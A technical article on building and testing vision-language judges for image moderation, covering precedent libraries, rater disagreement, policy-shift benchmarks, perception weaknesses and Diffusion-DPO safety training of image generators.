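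If the second decision is also wrong, the image stays out of the library. This keeps out bad explanations, but it also excludes images whose harm the model can't explain, which may be the examples a developer needs most.

To judge a new image, the system looks for the stored image with the most similar CLIP embedding. If the similarity is at or above a threshold, the system adds the stored image's policy and reason to the judge's prompt. It uses the stored image only to find the match, so the judge's guidance is still in words.

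Searching by image worked better than searching by caption. With the same threshold, it raised LLaVA's F1 score by 0.214, compared with 0.170 for captions. But in the main results, precedents raised LLaVA's score by only 0.061, so the ranking of the two methods is more reliable than the size of the gains.

### How much precedents help

Yang and colleagues tested their method on UnsafeBench, a collection of real and generated images with 11 policies. They used just 16 labeled images per policy to build the library. The table compares the F1 scores of judges given all 11 policy definitions with those of judges given retrieved precedents.

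| Policy | GPT-4o, definitions | GPT-4o, precedents | Claude 3 Sonnet, definitions | Claude 3 Sonnet, precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public and personal health | 0.273 | 0.743 | 0.406 | 0.736 |
| Spam | 0.290 | 0.659 | 0.303 | 0.546 |
| Illegal activity | 0.459 | 0.832 | 0.515 | 0.795 |
| Hate | 0.475 | 0.510 | 0.261 | 0.386 |
| Sexual | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.733 | 0.861 |
| All 11 policies | 0.584 | 0.726 | 0.569 | 0.691 |

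Precedents helped most with policies such as "public and personal health", whose names give little indication of which pictures they forbid. Precedents slightly lowered GPT-4o's score on sexual images, which it already recognized fairly well.

Much of the improvement came from finding the right policy among the 11. When GPT-4o considered only one policy at a time, precedents raised its score by 0.059, from 0.712 to 0.771. With all 11 policies, the gain was 0.142, more than twice as large. Both models in the table date from 2024, and newer ones may handle a long list of definitions better.

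Examples can also help a judge learn a new policy. Yang and colleagues trained LLaVA on ten policies and then gave it 16 images for the eleventh. With precedents, it caught 65 percent of violations of the new policy on average, compared with 36 percent for a version trained on written policies alone. The model with precedents had lower precision, at 67 percent against 78 percent.

### Deciding by vote

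A system can also take its verdict directly from the precedents. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, designed one for posts on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. A model first turns each post, including any pictures and video, into a structured summary that quotes the suspicious parts. The system then retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000. Case $c_i$ casts a vote for its own label if

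$$\text{similarity}(x, c_i) \geq \tau_i$$

where $x$ is the new post and $\tau_i$ is a threshold set for that case. Cases of subtle hostility have high thresholds, so they count only for very similar posts. The label with the most votes wins, and if no case is similar enough, a person decides.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on posts about hostility between men and women, then changed the policy so that 20 percent of the posts had a different correct label. After they updated the library, average recall over four risk levels fell from 83.9 to 82.8 percent. A fine-tuned model's recall fell from 76.6 to 65.6 percent. The library needed no retraining, but people still had to decide the affected cases again.

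The method suits posts whose hostility is mainly in the wording. It would probably work less well for the cut hands, because the summary would have to describe the difference that the reviewers could not.

### When similar examples mislead

Majumdar and colleagues compared written policies with examples on the same Bluesky posts. Gemini 3.5, their best judge, had an F1 score of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with examples and short definitions. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts were violations, so the two scores are effectively equal. With examples, one open model took about 6.5 times as long per post, and the commercial models cost about three times as much.

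Majumdar and colleagues tried random examples, typical examples of each violation, and the examples most similar to the post. The similar ones, which are what a precedent library supplies, did worst. Across ten models, the judges wrongly flagged 28.7 percent of harmless posts when given similar examples, 17.2 percent when given random ones and 13.6 percent when given typical ones. In many of these errors, the judges labeled a harmless post "rude". The researchers suspect that the models were matching superficial words and visual details.

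The mix of examples may have made this worse. The judges received ten examples of each kind of violation but only ten safe posts, and the safe posts came from verified organizations such as news outlets and universities. A harmless joke between friends looks more like a rude joke than a press release. Showing equal numbers of similar safe and unsafe examples, as Chen and colleagues did, would at least correct the imbalance.

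The same mistake can happen with pictures. A picture of a child walking past an arcade machine and one of the child playing on it may have almost identical embeddings, because the room, the lights and the child are the same. The library then needs both pictures, with opposite labels, and a judge that can recognize the difference between them.

### Whose judgment the examples carry

A precedent passes on the decision of whoever labeled it. The UnsafeBench researchers labeled their images themselves. At Xiaohongshu, 20 professional moderators did the labeling and had to redo it whenever a check found agreement of 95 percent or less. The Bluesky examples were the platform's own past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues considered 16 percent of the moderated posts in a separate sample of such decisions harmless, so the Bluesky examples probably included similar mistakes.

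Different people would have made somewhat different libraries. The DIVE dataset of Rastogi and colleagues, in which 637 raters scored 1,000 deliberately divisive images, shows how large the differences are. If a woman and a man rate the same kind of image, the chance that the woman gives the higher harm score is 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The chance is 0.57 that a Black rater scores higher than a White rater, and 0.503 that a rater aged 18 to 27 scores higher than one aged 44 or over. When raters judged how harmful other people would find the image, the chances fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for Black and White raters.

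These average differences are small, but younger Black raters stood out more. Agreement among those aged 18 to 27 was 39 percent higher than their agreement with everyone else.

Small differences can still change a small panel's verdict. Rastogi and colleagues simulated this by repeatedly drawing one panel of five raters from a single group and another five from the rest. Among 450 images chosen for possible bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters were each likely to flag 24 to 28 images (5 or 6 percent) that the other panel would pass. Raters trained in a safety policy also missed many images that the wider group considered biased.

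Asking a model to imitate the missing groups was a poor substitute. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small Gemma model to answer as a member of a group, its ratings correlated only weakly (about 0.23) with that group's real ratings. A larger model might do better. Generators tuned to user profiles avoid imposing one taste on everyone, but a service still needs a common decision about pictures that users share.

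A developer can show how much people disagreed about a precedent by storing their votes with it. If 11 of 20 people found a picture of a cut hand too gruesome, the judge should give that picture less weight than one that all 20 rejected.

### Turning people's reasons into principles

Raters can also explain their decisions, and their explanations may supply wording the developer had not thought of. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for chatbots in a method called Grounded Constitutional AI.

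One paper argues that a preference alone is ambiguous. For example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and a rater prefers the longer of two replies. A model might infer that people like detail, but the rater had written that the shorter reply seemed snarky and dismissive.

The method has a language model rewrite each reason as a general principle and then groups similar principles. The model summarizes the five most central principles in each group as one. A second step tests how well each summary predicts the raters' choices:

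$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{choices predicted correctly}}{\text{choices to which the principle applies} + 9}$$

The added 9 penalizes principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right about its only case scores 0.10, while one that is right in 90 cases out of 100 scores 0.83. Bell and colleagues took the top five and added five more from a survey about how AI should behave in general. They needed the survey because raters seldom mention dangers that a well-behaved chatbot never shows them.

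Of 51 people, 41 preferred this constitution to one inferred from the preferences alone. The survey principles may explain much of that result, since many participants praised the constitution's attention to safety, ethics and fairness. When 50 other people rated the principles one at a time, they did not prefer the new ones and rated the older method's principles slightly fairer.

The method has not been tested on images, where people may find it harder to give reasons. Raters in DIVE could comment on each rating, but left only about one comment for every six ratings. A rater who explains might write that a picture of a cut hand "turns my stomach". A language model could rewrite this as "avoid disturbing injuries", which is no clearer than the rule the developer started with. If the developer keeps each principle linked to the pictures behind it, a later reader can check what "disturbing"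 meant.

The scoring step could also reveal cases the written principles miss. If raters agree that a picture is unacceptable but none of the principles drawn from their reasons predicts this, the picture is a good candidate for the library.

### The costs of keeping precedents

A library covers only the kinds of cases that someone has already decided. For a new kind of harm, the nearest precedent may be irrelevant, so a similarity threshold and a human reviewer are useful. Lu and colleagues warn that labels with many cases can win votes because they are common, and that near-duplicates can multiply one labeling mistake.

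Precedents can also make decisions less consistent. If two reviewers decided similar pictures differently, the verdict on a new picture depends on which decision the system retrieves. The system may retrieve different precedents from one run to the next. When Lu and colleagues had general models summarize the same posts five times, the five closest cases changed for 8 to 23 percent of posts, depending on the model and the type of post. With their own summarizing model, trained for the task, the five cases were the same every time.

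Finally, a library of violations is a collection of harmful images that staff have to look at, and a leak could hurt the people pictured. A developer generally cannot lawfully keep images of child sexual abuse as ordinary examples, and UnsafeBench contains none. Reference photographs of real people raise similar privacy concerns. For less serious material, a developer could delete the picture and keep only its embedding, label and reason. But reviewers then could not check the decision against the picture, and the developer could not make a new embedding when a better model came out.

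### Choosing a rule, examples or both

Examples are worth these costs only where a rule falls short. A developer can find out with a few hundred borderline pictures, such as the cut hands, by going through the following steps:

1. Check that the picture contains the deciding fact. If the question is whether the injured scout agreed to appear, neither a sharper rule nor more examples will answer it, and the service has to get the information elsewhere.

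2. Ask a varied group of people to judge the pictures without seeing any rule. Record their votes and reasons, and set aside some of the pictures for a final test.

3. Write a rule from the reasons and have the judge apply it. If the judge agrees with the group about as often as members of the group agree with one another, the rule is enough.

4. Sort the remaining mistakes. If the pictures share a feature that people can name, such as exposed bone, add it to the rule. If people agree about a picture but can't say why, make it a precedent and store it with a similar picture that has the opposite label. If people are split, someone with responsibility for the policy has to decide and record the reason.

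5. Compare the rule alone, the examples alone and the two together on the pictures set aside in step 2. Include harmless pictures that closely resemble violations. Majumdar and colleagues did not test a full policy together with examples, so their results can't settle whether the combination is worth the extra cost.

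## Testing whether a judge sees what matters and follows the policy

Testing a judge on held-out pictures shows how often it is wrong, but not why. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) give an example where the reason matters. They showed QwenGuard, a vision-language model trained for safety checks, a picture of an old revolver in what looks like a museum display. The policy banned glorifying violence but explicitly allowed guns in museum exhibits. QwenGuard judged the picture unsafe and explained that the image had no educational content about firearms.

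QwenGuard may have missed the signs that the gun was in a museum. Or it may have detected them and still applied the rule from its training, under which any gun was suspect. A sharper image or a model with better vision could fix the first problem. The second requires a model that applies the policy it is given. The output is "unsafe" in both cases, so a developer needs tests that tell them apart.

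### One picture under opposed policies

One way to test whether a judge follows the policy is to keep the picture fixed and change the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark released in July 2026. The benchmark has 2,000 cases made from 265 images and 28 policies. For 262 of the images, the right answer is to block the image in at least one case and allow it in another.

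The policies cover seven subjects, including nudity, violence, privacy and text inside images, and each subject's policy has versions for different products. A social network's privacy policy allows clear faces and license plates but blocks identity cards, phone numbers and addresses. A street-map service's policy also blocks faces and license plates, so it would block a selfie that the social network allows. In each case the judge receives seven policies, one per subject, and should block the image if it breaks any of them.

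Nobody labeled the images as acceptable or unacceptable. Three vision-language models answered yes-or-no questions about what each image contains, such as whether a face is clear enough to recognize, and the majority answer counted. A program then applied each policy as a formula. The street-map policy is

$$\text{block} = \text{face} \lor \text{license plate} \lor \text{identity or bank card} \lor \text{phone number or address}$$

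CLUE splits rules into preconditions in much the same way, but here the formulas produce the correct answers. Anyone who doubts a label can trace it to a particular fact and rule. The facts are less certain because they come from models. The three models all agreed on 97.5 percent of 475,569 answers, but many of the questions were probably easy, such as whether a landscape contains a bank card, and the models may share mistakes. Human reviewers who were shown the labels considered 95 percent of them reasonable.

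### Why a judge can score well and ignore the policy

The benchmark's main measure is a paired score. Song and colleagues take all the cases that share an image and a subject, and form every pair in which one policy permits the image and the other forbids it. The judge earns credit for a pair only if it answers correctly under both policies. For image $x$ and subject $c$, the score is

$$s_{x,c} = \frac{\text{opposed pairs with both answers correct}}{\text{all opposed pairs}}$$

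and the final score is the average over all such groups. Suppose a selfie appears under two policies that permit it and one that forbids it, which makes two opposed pairs. A judge that blocks it under the forbidding policy and under one of the permitting ones gets 1 out of 2. A judge that allows it every time gets 0, even though two of its three answers are right.

Two simple strategies provide baselines for the results. If half the cases are violations, a judge that blocks everything has an F1 score of 67 out of 100 and a paired score of 0. A judge that flips a coin has an F1 score of about 50 and a paired score of about 25, because it gets both answers in a pair right a quarter of the time.

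| Judge | F1 | Paired score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | 51.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4 | 27.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 | 6.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.2 |
| People | 90.1 | not reported | not reported |

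GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialized guardrail, has a respectable F1 score but does far worse than random guessing on the paired score. A paired score that low is possible only if the model gives the same answer under both policies almost every time. The best general model in the test, Gemini 3 Flash, judged about half the opposed pairs correctly. Newer general models may do better.

A judge can also get a low paired score because it fails to see a detail in the picture. If it misses a small license plate, it will allow the picture under both privacy policies and fail the pair, even if it understands both policies. The developer can check for this by asking the judge separately whether the picture contains a license plate. If it answers yes but still allows the picture on the street map, it detected the plate but didn't apply the policy correctly.

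### Training on matched pairs

PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which had the highest paired score, is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Song and colleagues trained for this task in two stages. The first stage used 3,000 examples of images with sets of policies. The researchers shuffled the order and names of the rules so that the model could not rely on a rule's position.

The second stage used 1,908 boundary pairs. In each pair the image stays the same, one policy forbids it and the other permits it. The model learns the correct answer to each case, and training also adds a penalty:

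$$\text{penalty} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - (s_{\text{forbid}} - s_{\text{permit}})\bigr)$$

Here $s_{\text{forbid}}$ and $s_{\text{permit}}$ are the model's scores for "violation" under the forbidding and permitting policies, and $m$ is the gap the developer wants between them. Suppose $m$ is 2 and the model gives a selfie 3.0 under the street-map policy and 2.5 under the social network's. The gap is 0.5, so the penalty is 1.5. Raising both scores by the same amount for every selfie would leave the penalty unchanged, so the model can reduce it only by responding to the difference between the policies.

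When the researchers left this penalty out of the second stage, the F1 score fell from 72.9 after the first stage to 59.2, instead of rising to 76.9. During the second stage, the paired score fell from 83.1 to 73.8 for policies of the kind used in the first stage, but rose from 57.5 to 70.4 for held-out policies. The average rose by less than two points, so most of the improvement over the original model's 4.8 came from the first stage. A smaller, 3B version gained nothing on held-out policies.

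Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for the benchmark, had a higher F1 score than PolicyShiftGuard-7B on the held-out policies (74.2 against 67.0) but a lower paired score (55.9 against 70.4).

One held-out policy, for a bank's identity check, blocks every picture except those of identity documents and bank cards, so a photograph of a beach is a violation. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right in 15.3 percent of the privacy cases under this policy, compared with 92.0 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. PolicyShiftGuard-7B had probably learned to look for forbidden things, and a photograph of a beach contains none. This is the only privacy policy in the held-out part of the benchmark, so the privacy cases there cannot form opposed pairs, and the failure does not lower the paired score.

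### When written reasoning helps

Song and colleagues trained versions of a judge to go through the policy in writing before answering, and these did worse than versions that answered directly. After the first training stage, the 7B model's F1 score was 64.0 with written reasoning and 72.9 without it. After the second, the scores were 64.6 and 76.9, but this gap may partly reflect a difference in training, because the reasoning version had gone through reinforcement learning instead of training on boundary pairs.

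Their explanation is that the short format trains the decision directly. The answer is just "false", or "true" with the number of the broken policy, so nearly all of the training goes into getting the verdict right. A three-sentence explanation mostly describes the picture and the rule, and a model can learn to write those descriptions fluently without improving its verdicts much.

Reasoning did help models without this training. The paired score of the general model Qwen3.5-35B rose from 18.6 to 29.8 when it reasoned first, but each case took 13 seconds instead of 0.1.

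*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, found a smaller benefit in a model trained to work both ways. In slow mode, the model checks the active rules one by one in writing. On 2,000 cases testing whether it followed the rules supplied with each case, it was right 74.2 percent of the time in slow mode and 72.0 percent in fast mode. The slow mode took about 7.3 seconds per case and the fast mode 0.4. A hybrid mode, which reasons only when the first answer has low confidence, was right 73.8 percent of the time and took 0.7 seconds on average. The hybrid mode looks like the best of the three for a busy service.

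SingGuard was better than the general model Qwen3-VL-8B at enforcing new bans, but no better at accepting new permissions. When a new rule banned something that the usual policy allowed, SingGuard's slow mode was right in 57.0 percent of cases and Qwen3-VL-8B in 38.0 percent. When the active policy allowed something that the usual policy banned, SingGuard's slow mode was right in 72.2 percent of cases and Qwen3-VL-8B in 73.8 percent.

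### Changing the picture instead of the policy

SafeEditBench, which Piao and colleagues released in March 2026, varies both the policy and the picture. The researchers started with unsafe pictures and had a Google image editor change only the harmful part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. The background, people and lighting stay nearly the same, so a judge can't rely on the general look of the scene. Human annotators labeled the 62 pairs under five policies, which range from one that allows everything to one that forbids even a kiss, under which 59 percent of the pictures are unsafe.

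The results show that detecting unsafe pictures and following a policy are separate skills. Piao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning on pictures with policies to produce SafeGuard-VL-RL. The F1 score rose from 41.7 to 62.4 on UnsafeBench, which has one fixed set of categories, but fell from 48.7 to 45.6 on SafeEditBench. Training on edited pairs instead gave a SafeEditBench score of 49.4, less than one point above the untrained model, and with only 62 pairs that gap could easily be chance. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which started from the same model, scored 61.7 on SafeEditBench in tests by Song and colleagues, which is some evidence that its training carries over to policies written by other people.

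Training on a single policy can be worse than no training. A version fine-tuned only on the most permissive policy called every picture safe, so it scored 100 percent on that policy and had an F1 score of 0 on the other four. QwenGuard had also lost some general ability. When the researchers showed it a street, asked how many cars were approaching, and told it to reply with a single letter, it wrote a safety assessment instead.

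### New categories and hateful images

A developer may also need a judge to apply a category that was not in its training. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SafeVision* with eight new categories, including gambling, bullying and cults. Each judge received written definitions and four examples described in words. The SafeVision model did about as well as general models such as GPT-4o, and much better than two other specialized guardrails. One of its training exercises removes the correct category from the policy and teaches the model not to give that category as its answer, which may have kept the model from relying on a memorized list.

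Xu and colleagues did not test the same picture under opposed policies, so it is unknown whether SafeVision would allow a picture of a poker table in a casino's app and block it in a school's. SafeVision's lead over GPT-4o was also much larger on the researchers' own test. On their large collection of pictures, SafeVision was right 92.0 percent of the time and GPT-4o 83.4 percent. On UnsafeBench, which other researchers made, the figures were 71.4 and 70.3 percent. Xu and colleagues included a harmful picture in their collection only if four vision-language models all agreed on its category, so the collection probably contains few pictures that are hard for such models to classify.

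SafeVision was weakest on hate. It caught 41 of 72 hateful pictures, or 57 percent, and its F1 score was 0.69. GPT-4o caught 65 percent.

SingGuard did better on a different test, a collection of hateful memes from Facebook, where its three sizes had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.86. These are still well below its scores for weapons (0.95 to 0.98) and violence (1.00). Two large general models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, did only slightly better on the memes, scoring 0.88 and 0.87.

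*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) is deliberately hard because it includes near-copies of hateful memes in which a different picture or caption makes the meme harmless. For example, a caption about smelling nice is a compliment above a rose but an insult above a skunk. A judge has to read the words, recognize the picture and work out what they mean together. People were right about 85 percent of the time, so part of the difficulty comes from the labels.

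### What judges fail to notice

Vision-language models have largely overcome some older weaknesses in perception. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, asked models whether one object was on, under, or to the left or right of another. A model that nearly matched people on a standard test of questions about pictures was right only 56 percent of the time, while people were right 99 percent of the time. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, later tested larger models on generated pictures of two household objects placed in one of four directions, and concluded that this kind of judgment had become easy.

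Models have also become better at reading text in images. In 2020, a Facebook filter missed the words "breast cancer". Gemini 3 Flash was right in 91 percent of the PolicyShiftBench cases under a held-out policy on profanity, scams and web links inside pictures.

AI models had more trouble with bodies than with objects. Parthasarathy and colleagues used a 3D model to render 50,000 pictures of a human figure, and in half of the pictures they bent the joints in ways no person could manage. People spotted the distorted figures easily, but the AI models did much worse. Those models date from 2024, and the renderings are simpler than real pictures. Still, a judge with this weakness could miss a broken arm in a picture without blood, and so fail to apply a rule about injuries.

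Models can miscount when a picture differs from the usual version of its subject. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by altering familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal. Leading models at the time counted correctly only 17 percent of the time, because they tended to give the usual number. The no-image bias that CLUE corrects has a similar origin. Generated images are often unusual, so it is especially risky to judge them with a model that reports what is normally there.

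A judge may also miss a relevant detail because it is small. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) found that models answered less accurately when the object they were asked about took up less of the picture. The models often attended to the right place even when they gave the wrong answer, and enlarging that part of the picture improved accuracy. A developer can likewise give the judge close-ups of hands, labels and screens along with the full picture.

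Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) found in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* that models like CLIP often did no better than chance when a caption said that something was absent. CLUE uses CLIP to discard irrelevant rules, so it could wrongly discard a rule such as "no cyclist without a helmet" before it reaches the main judge. It is safer to search for cyclists and then ask the judge whether each one is wearing a helmet.

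Some policies depend on where a person is looking. A picture of a man on a beach may be harmless if he is watching the sea and voyeuristic if he is watching a woman change her clothes. In *Can Vision Language Models Infer Human Gaze Direction?* (2025), Zhang, Feng and colleagues showed 111 models photographs of people looking at one of several objects. Ninety-four did no better than guessing, while people were almost always right.

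The meaning of a gesture varies by country. Crossed fingers mean good luck in the United States but are obscene in Vietnam. Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) collected 288 gesture-country pairs in *Mind the Gesture* and found that vision-language models tended to default to American meanings. A judge may detect the crossed fingers perfectly but lack the information to interpret them. A policy for Vietnam can supply that information by naming the gesture.

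Companies have since replaced most of the models in these tests, and some of the weaknesses may have disappeared, as the one with left and right did. A developer can test for each of them in whichever judge the service will use.

### Benchmarks for judges of generated images

Several benchmarks test how well a model judges the output of image generators, mostly by showing it two pictures for one prompt and asking which is better. An early one, *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), covered safety, bias, image quality and how well a picture matches its prompt. GPT-4o was the best judge overall. On safety and bias, open vision-language models did better than small models trained only to score pictures, but they did worse on quality and prompt matching.

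*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) is harder and uses 1,000 expert-labeled pairs for each of four tasks, including generating images from text and editing them. GPT-4o agreed with the experts 59 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Gemini 3 Pro reached 75 to 80 percent, and people were above 90. This is fast progress in a year and a half, but none of the four tasks is about safety, so a judge that scores well could still wrongly block an image of a museum's revolver.

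A judge and a person can also agree on the overall winner for different reasons. Parthasarathy and colleagues had more than 40 people compare pairs of pictures on six qualities, such as style and anatomy, and then give an overall rating. GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated with theirs at 0.46. Whether the right objects were present had little to do with people's overall ratings but was closely tied to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Only one person rated each pair, so some of the disagreement reflects individual taste.

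### A test that separates the two failures

A developer can combine the methods of SafeEditBench and PolicyShiftBench. For example, the developer could give the judge a picture of a hand with an open cut and a copy in which a bandage covers the cut, and test both under two policies. A school app's policy forbids open wounds, while a first-aid publisher's policy allows them. Of the four cases, the judge should block only the uncovered cut under the school app's policy.

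| Judge | Cut, school policy | Bandage, school policy | Cut, first-aid policy | Bandage, first-aid policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Block | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Detects the cut but ignores the policy | Block | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Follows the policy but can't tell cut from bandage | Block | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Never blocks | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The last three judges each get three of the four answers right, so each would score 75 percent on accuracy. If a set counts only when all four answers are correct, all three score 0, and the pattern of errors suggests the cause. A judge that guessed at random would get a full set right one time in 16.

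The full test has five steps:

1. Make the picture pairs. Change one relevant detail in each, and cover the weaknesses that matter for the product, such as gaze or small labels. Edit the violating picture too, in some harmless way, because otherwise the judge might recognize the safe one by traces of editing. Leave out cases that depend on consent or on who a person is.

2. Write the opposed policies. Keep the wording the same except for the rule under test. Include some policies with exceptions and some that list only what is allowed, like the bank's.

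3. Have people label the cases without seeing the judge's answer. First ask them what the picture shows, then give them the policy and ask for a verdict. In the checks of PolicyShiftBench, people who answered without seeing the labels matched them in 88 to 90 percent of cases, while reviewers who saw the labels accepted 95 percent. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of the task, but people may also go along with an answer that is already in front of them.

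4. Give the judge each case in a new conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next, and vary the order of the rules. In another conversation, ask it only what the picture shows. If it reports the open cut correctly but gives the wrong verdict, the fault probably lies in how it applies the policy.

5. Count the sets in which all four answers are correct, and use enough of them. If a judge gets 70 percent of 200 sets right, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. With 20 sets it is about 20 points, which is enough to reject a judge that ignores the policy but not to choose between two good ones.

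## Training a diffusion model on the judge's preferences

A judge that gets most of these four-case sets right can also help train the generator. The developer generates several pictures for one prompt, uses the judge to identify which ones break the policy, and pairs an acceptable picture with a violating one. The developer then trains the generator on many such pairs.

### The Diffusion-DPO loss

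A diffusion model doesn't report how likely it is to draw a given picture. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace, Dang and colleagues adapted from a method for language models, uses the denoising error as a substitute. For a finished picture $x$ with added noise $\epsilon$, this error is

$$e_\theta(x) = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ is the generator's prediction of the noise. A small error means, roughly, that the generator is likely to draw this picture for this prompt. The loss for one preference pair is

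$$L = -\log \sigma\Bigl(-\beta\bigl[(e_\theta(x^+) - e_{\text{ref}}(x^+)) - (e_\theta(x^-) - e_{\text{ref}}(x^-))\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here $x^+$ is the preferred picture and $x^-$ the rejected one. The term $e_{\text{ref}}$ is the error of a frozen copy of the original generator, so each inner bracket measures how much the error on one picture has changed since training began. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the generator moves from the original, because with a large $\beta$ even a small change brings the loss close to zero. (This version of the formula folds a few other constants into $\beta$.)

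Suppose $\beta$ is 250 and both errors start at 0.100. Training could end in either of two ways:

| | Error on preferred picture | Error on rejected picture | Difference between the changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Preferred picture becomes more likely | 0.098 | 0.106 | −0.002 − 0.006 = −0.008 | 0.13 |
| Both pictures become less likely | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.003 − 0.011 = −0.008 | 0.13 |

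The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the difference between the two changes. But when both errors rise, the generator is worse at drawing the picture it was supposed to learn. A developer who trains on pictures of open cuts and bandaged hands could end up with a generator that draws neither properly.

### Protecting the preferred picture

This happened when Fu, Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pairs of pictures that people had ranked (*Diffusion-SDPO*, 2025). The gap between the two errors widened as intended, but both errors rose. After long training, the pictures had oversaturated colors and damaged textures.

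Their remedy weakens the push away from the rejected picture whenever it would harm the preferred one. Let $g^+$ be the gradient of the error on the preferred picture, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises this error fastest, and let $g^-$ be the same for the rejected picture. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the error on the preferred picture by about

$$-\eta\bigl(\lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - \lambda\, g^+ \cdot g^-\bigr)$$

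where $\lambda$ is the strength of the push away from the rejected picture. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. If $g^+ \cdot g^-$ is zero or negative, the push does no harm. If it is positive, the gradients point partly the same way, and raising one error tends to raise the other.

For example, let $\lVert g^+ \rVert^2$ be 4 and $g^+ \cdot g^-$ be 8. With $\lambda = 1$, the error on the preferred picture rises by $4\eta$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it stays the same. Diffusion-SDPO calculates this limit at every step and stays below it by a safety margin $\mu$:

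$$\lambda = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\lVert g^+ \rVert^2}{g^+ \cdot g^-}$$

with a maximum of 1. A margin of 0.6 gives $\lambda = 0.2$ in the example, and the error falls by $2.4\eta$. Computing these gradients for all the weights would be slow, so Fu and colleagues use the gradients for the generator's output. A training step then takes 184 seconds instead of 183, compared with 314 for the full calculation, and the results are almost identical.

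With Stable Diffusion 1.5, pictures from the safeguarded version beat those from plain Diffusion-DPO 68 percent of the time, averaged over five automatic scores for qualities such as beauty and prompt matching. The safeguarded version beat the original model 77 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for plain Diffusion-DPO. The improvement on SDXL was small. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on only the preferred pictures, with no rejected ones, worked about as well as the safeguarded version, but doing the same with SDXL made it slightly worse.

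None of the five scores measures safety. Safety pairs may need the safeguard more than ordinary pairs, because a safe and an unsafe version of one scene look alike and their gradients probably point in similar directions. Fu and colleagues did not test this. Their guarantee is also approximate, since it assumes small training steps and relies on the shortcut for the gradients.

### AlignGuard's pairs of safe and unsafe pictures

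Work on Diffusion-DPO for safety began in December 2024 with *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with 723 harmful concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. For each concept, a language model wrote prompts describing a harmful scene. A language model then rewrote each prompt to remove the harm, and the generator produced an image for both versions. This gave 23,690 pairs of prompts, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing.

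Each pair of pictures appears in training twice, once with the unsafe prompt and once with the safe prompt, and the safe picture is preferred both times. The first use teaches the generator to ignore the harmful part of a request, and the second helps it keep following ordinary prompts. When Liu and colleagues left out the second use, the share of unsafe pictures after training was 0.16 instead of 0.07, and the pictures matched ordinary prompts less well.

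A chatbot usually refuses a harmful request, and the closest equivalent for an image generator is a blank picture. Liu and colleagues used a black image as the preferred picture, but the share of unsafe pictures fell only to 0.21 and the quality of ordinary pictures suffered. When the preferred picture was an unsafe one with a warning sign on top, the share was 0.16. Pairing a bloody street scene with a similar scene without blood singles out the blood, whereas a black image differs from the bloody scene in every respect.

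Training on one set of pairs for all categories worked less well than training on a separate set for each. The same object can be safe or unsafe depending on the scene, such as a knife in a kitchen or in an assault, and Liu and colleagues suspected that a single model had too much variety to learn. They therefore trained one "expert" per category. Each expert is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the generator, and took about two hours to train for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

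Running seven adapters together would be slow, and they could interfere with one another. Liu and colleagues merged them into one. They fed 100 unsafe prompts to each adapter and recorded which one responded most strongly at each neuron. The merged adapter takes each neuron from the adapter that most often had the strongest response there. Its unsafe share was between 0.04 and 0.09 in every category, compared with 0.16 to 0.22 for a single adapter trained on all the data.

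Whether the experts specialize is less clear. The hate expert reduced unsafe sexual pictures more than the sexual expert did (to 0.11, compared with 0.16), and it had the best average of the seven. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features, such as blood in both violence and self-harm. Merging the experts clearly helped, but the evidence only partly supports their explanation of why.

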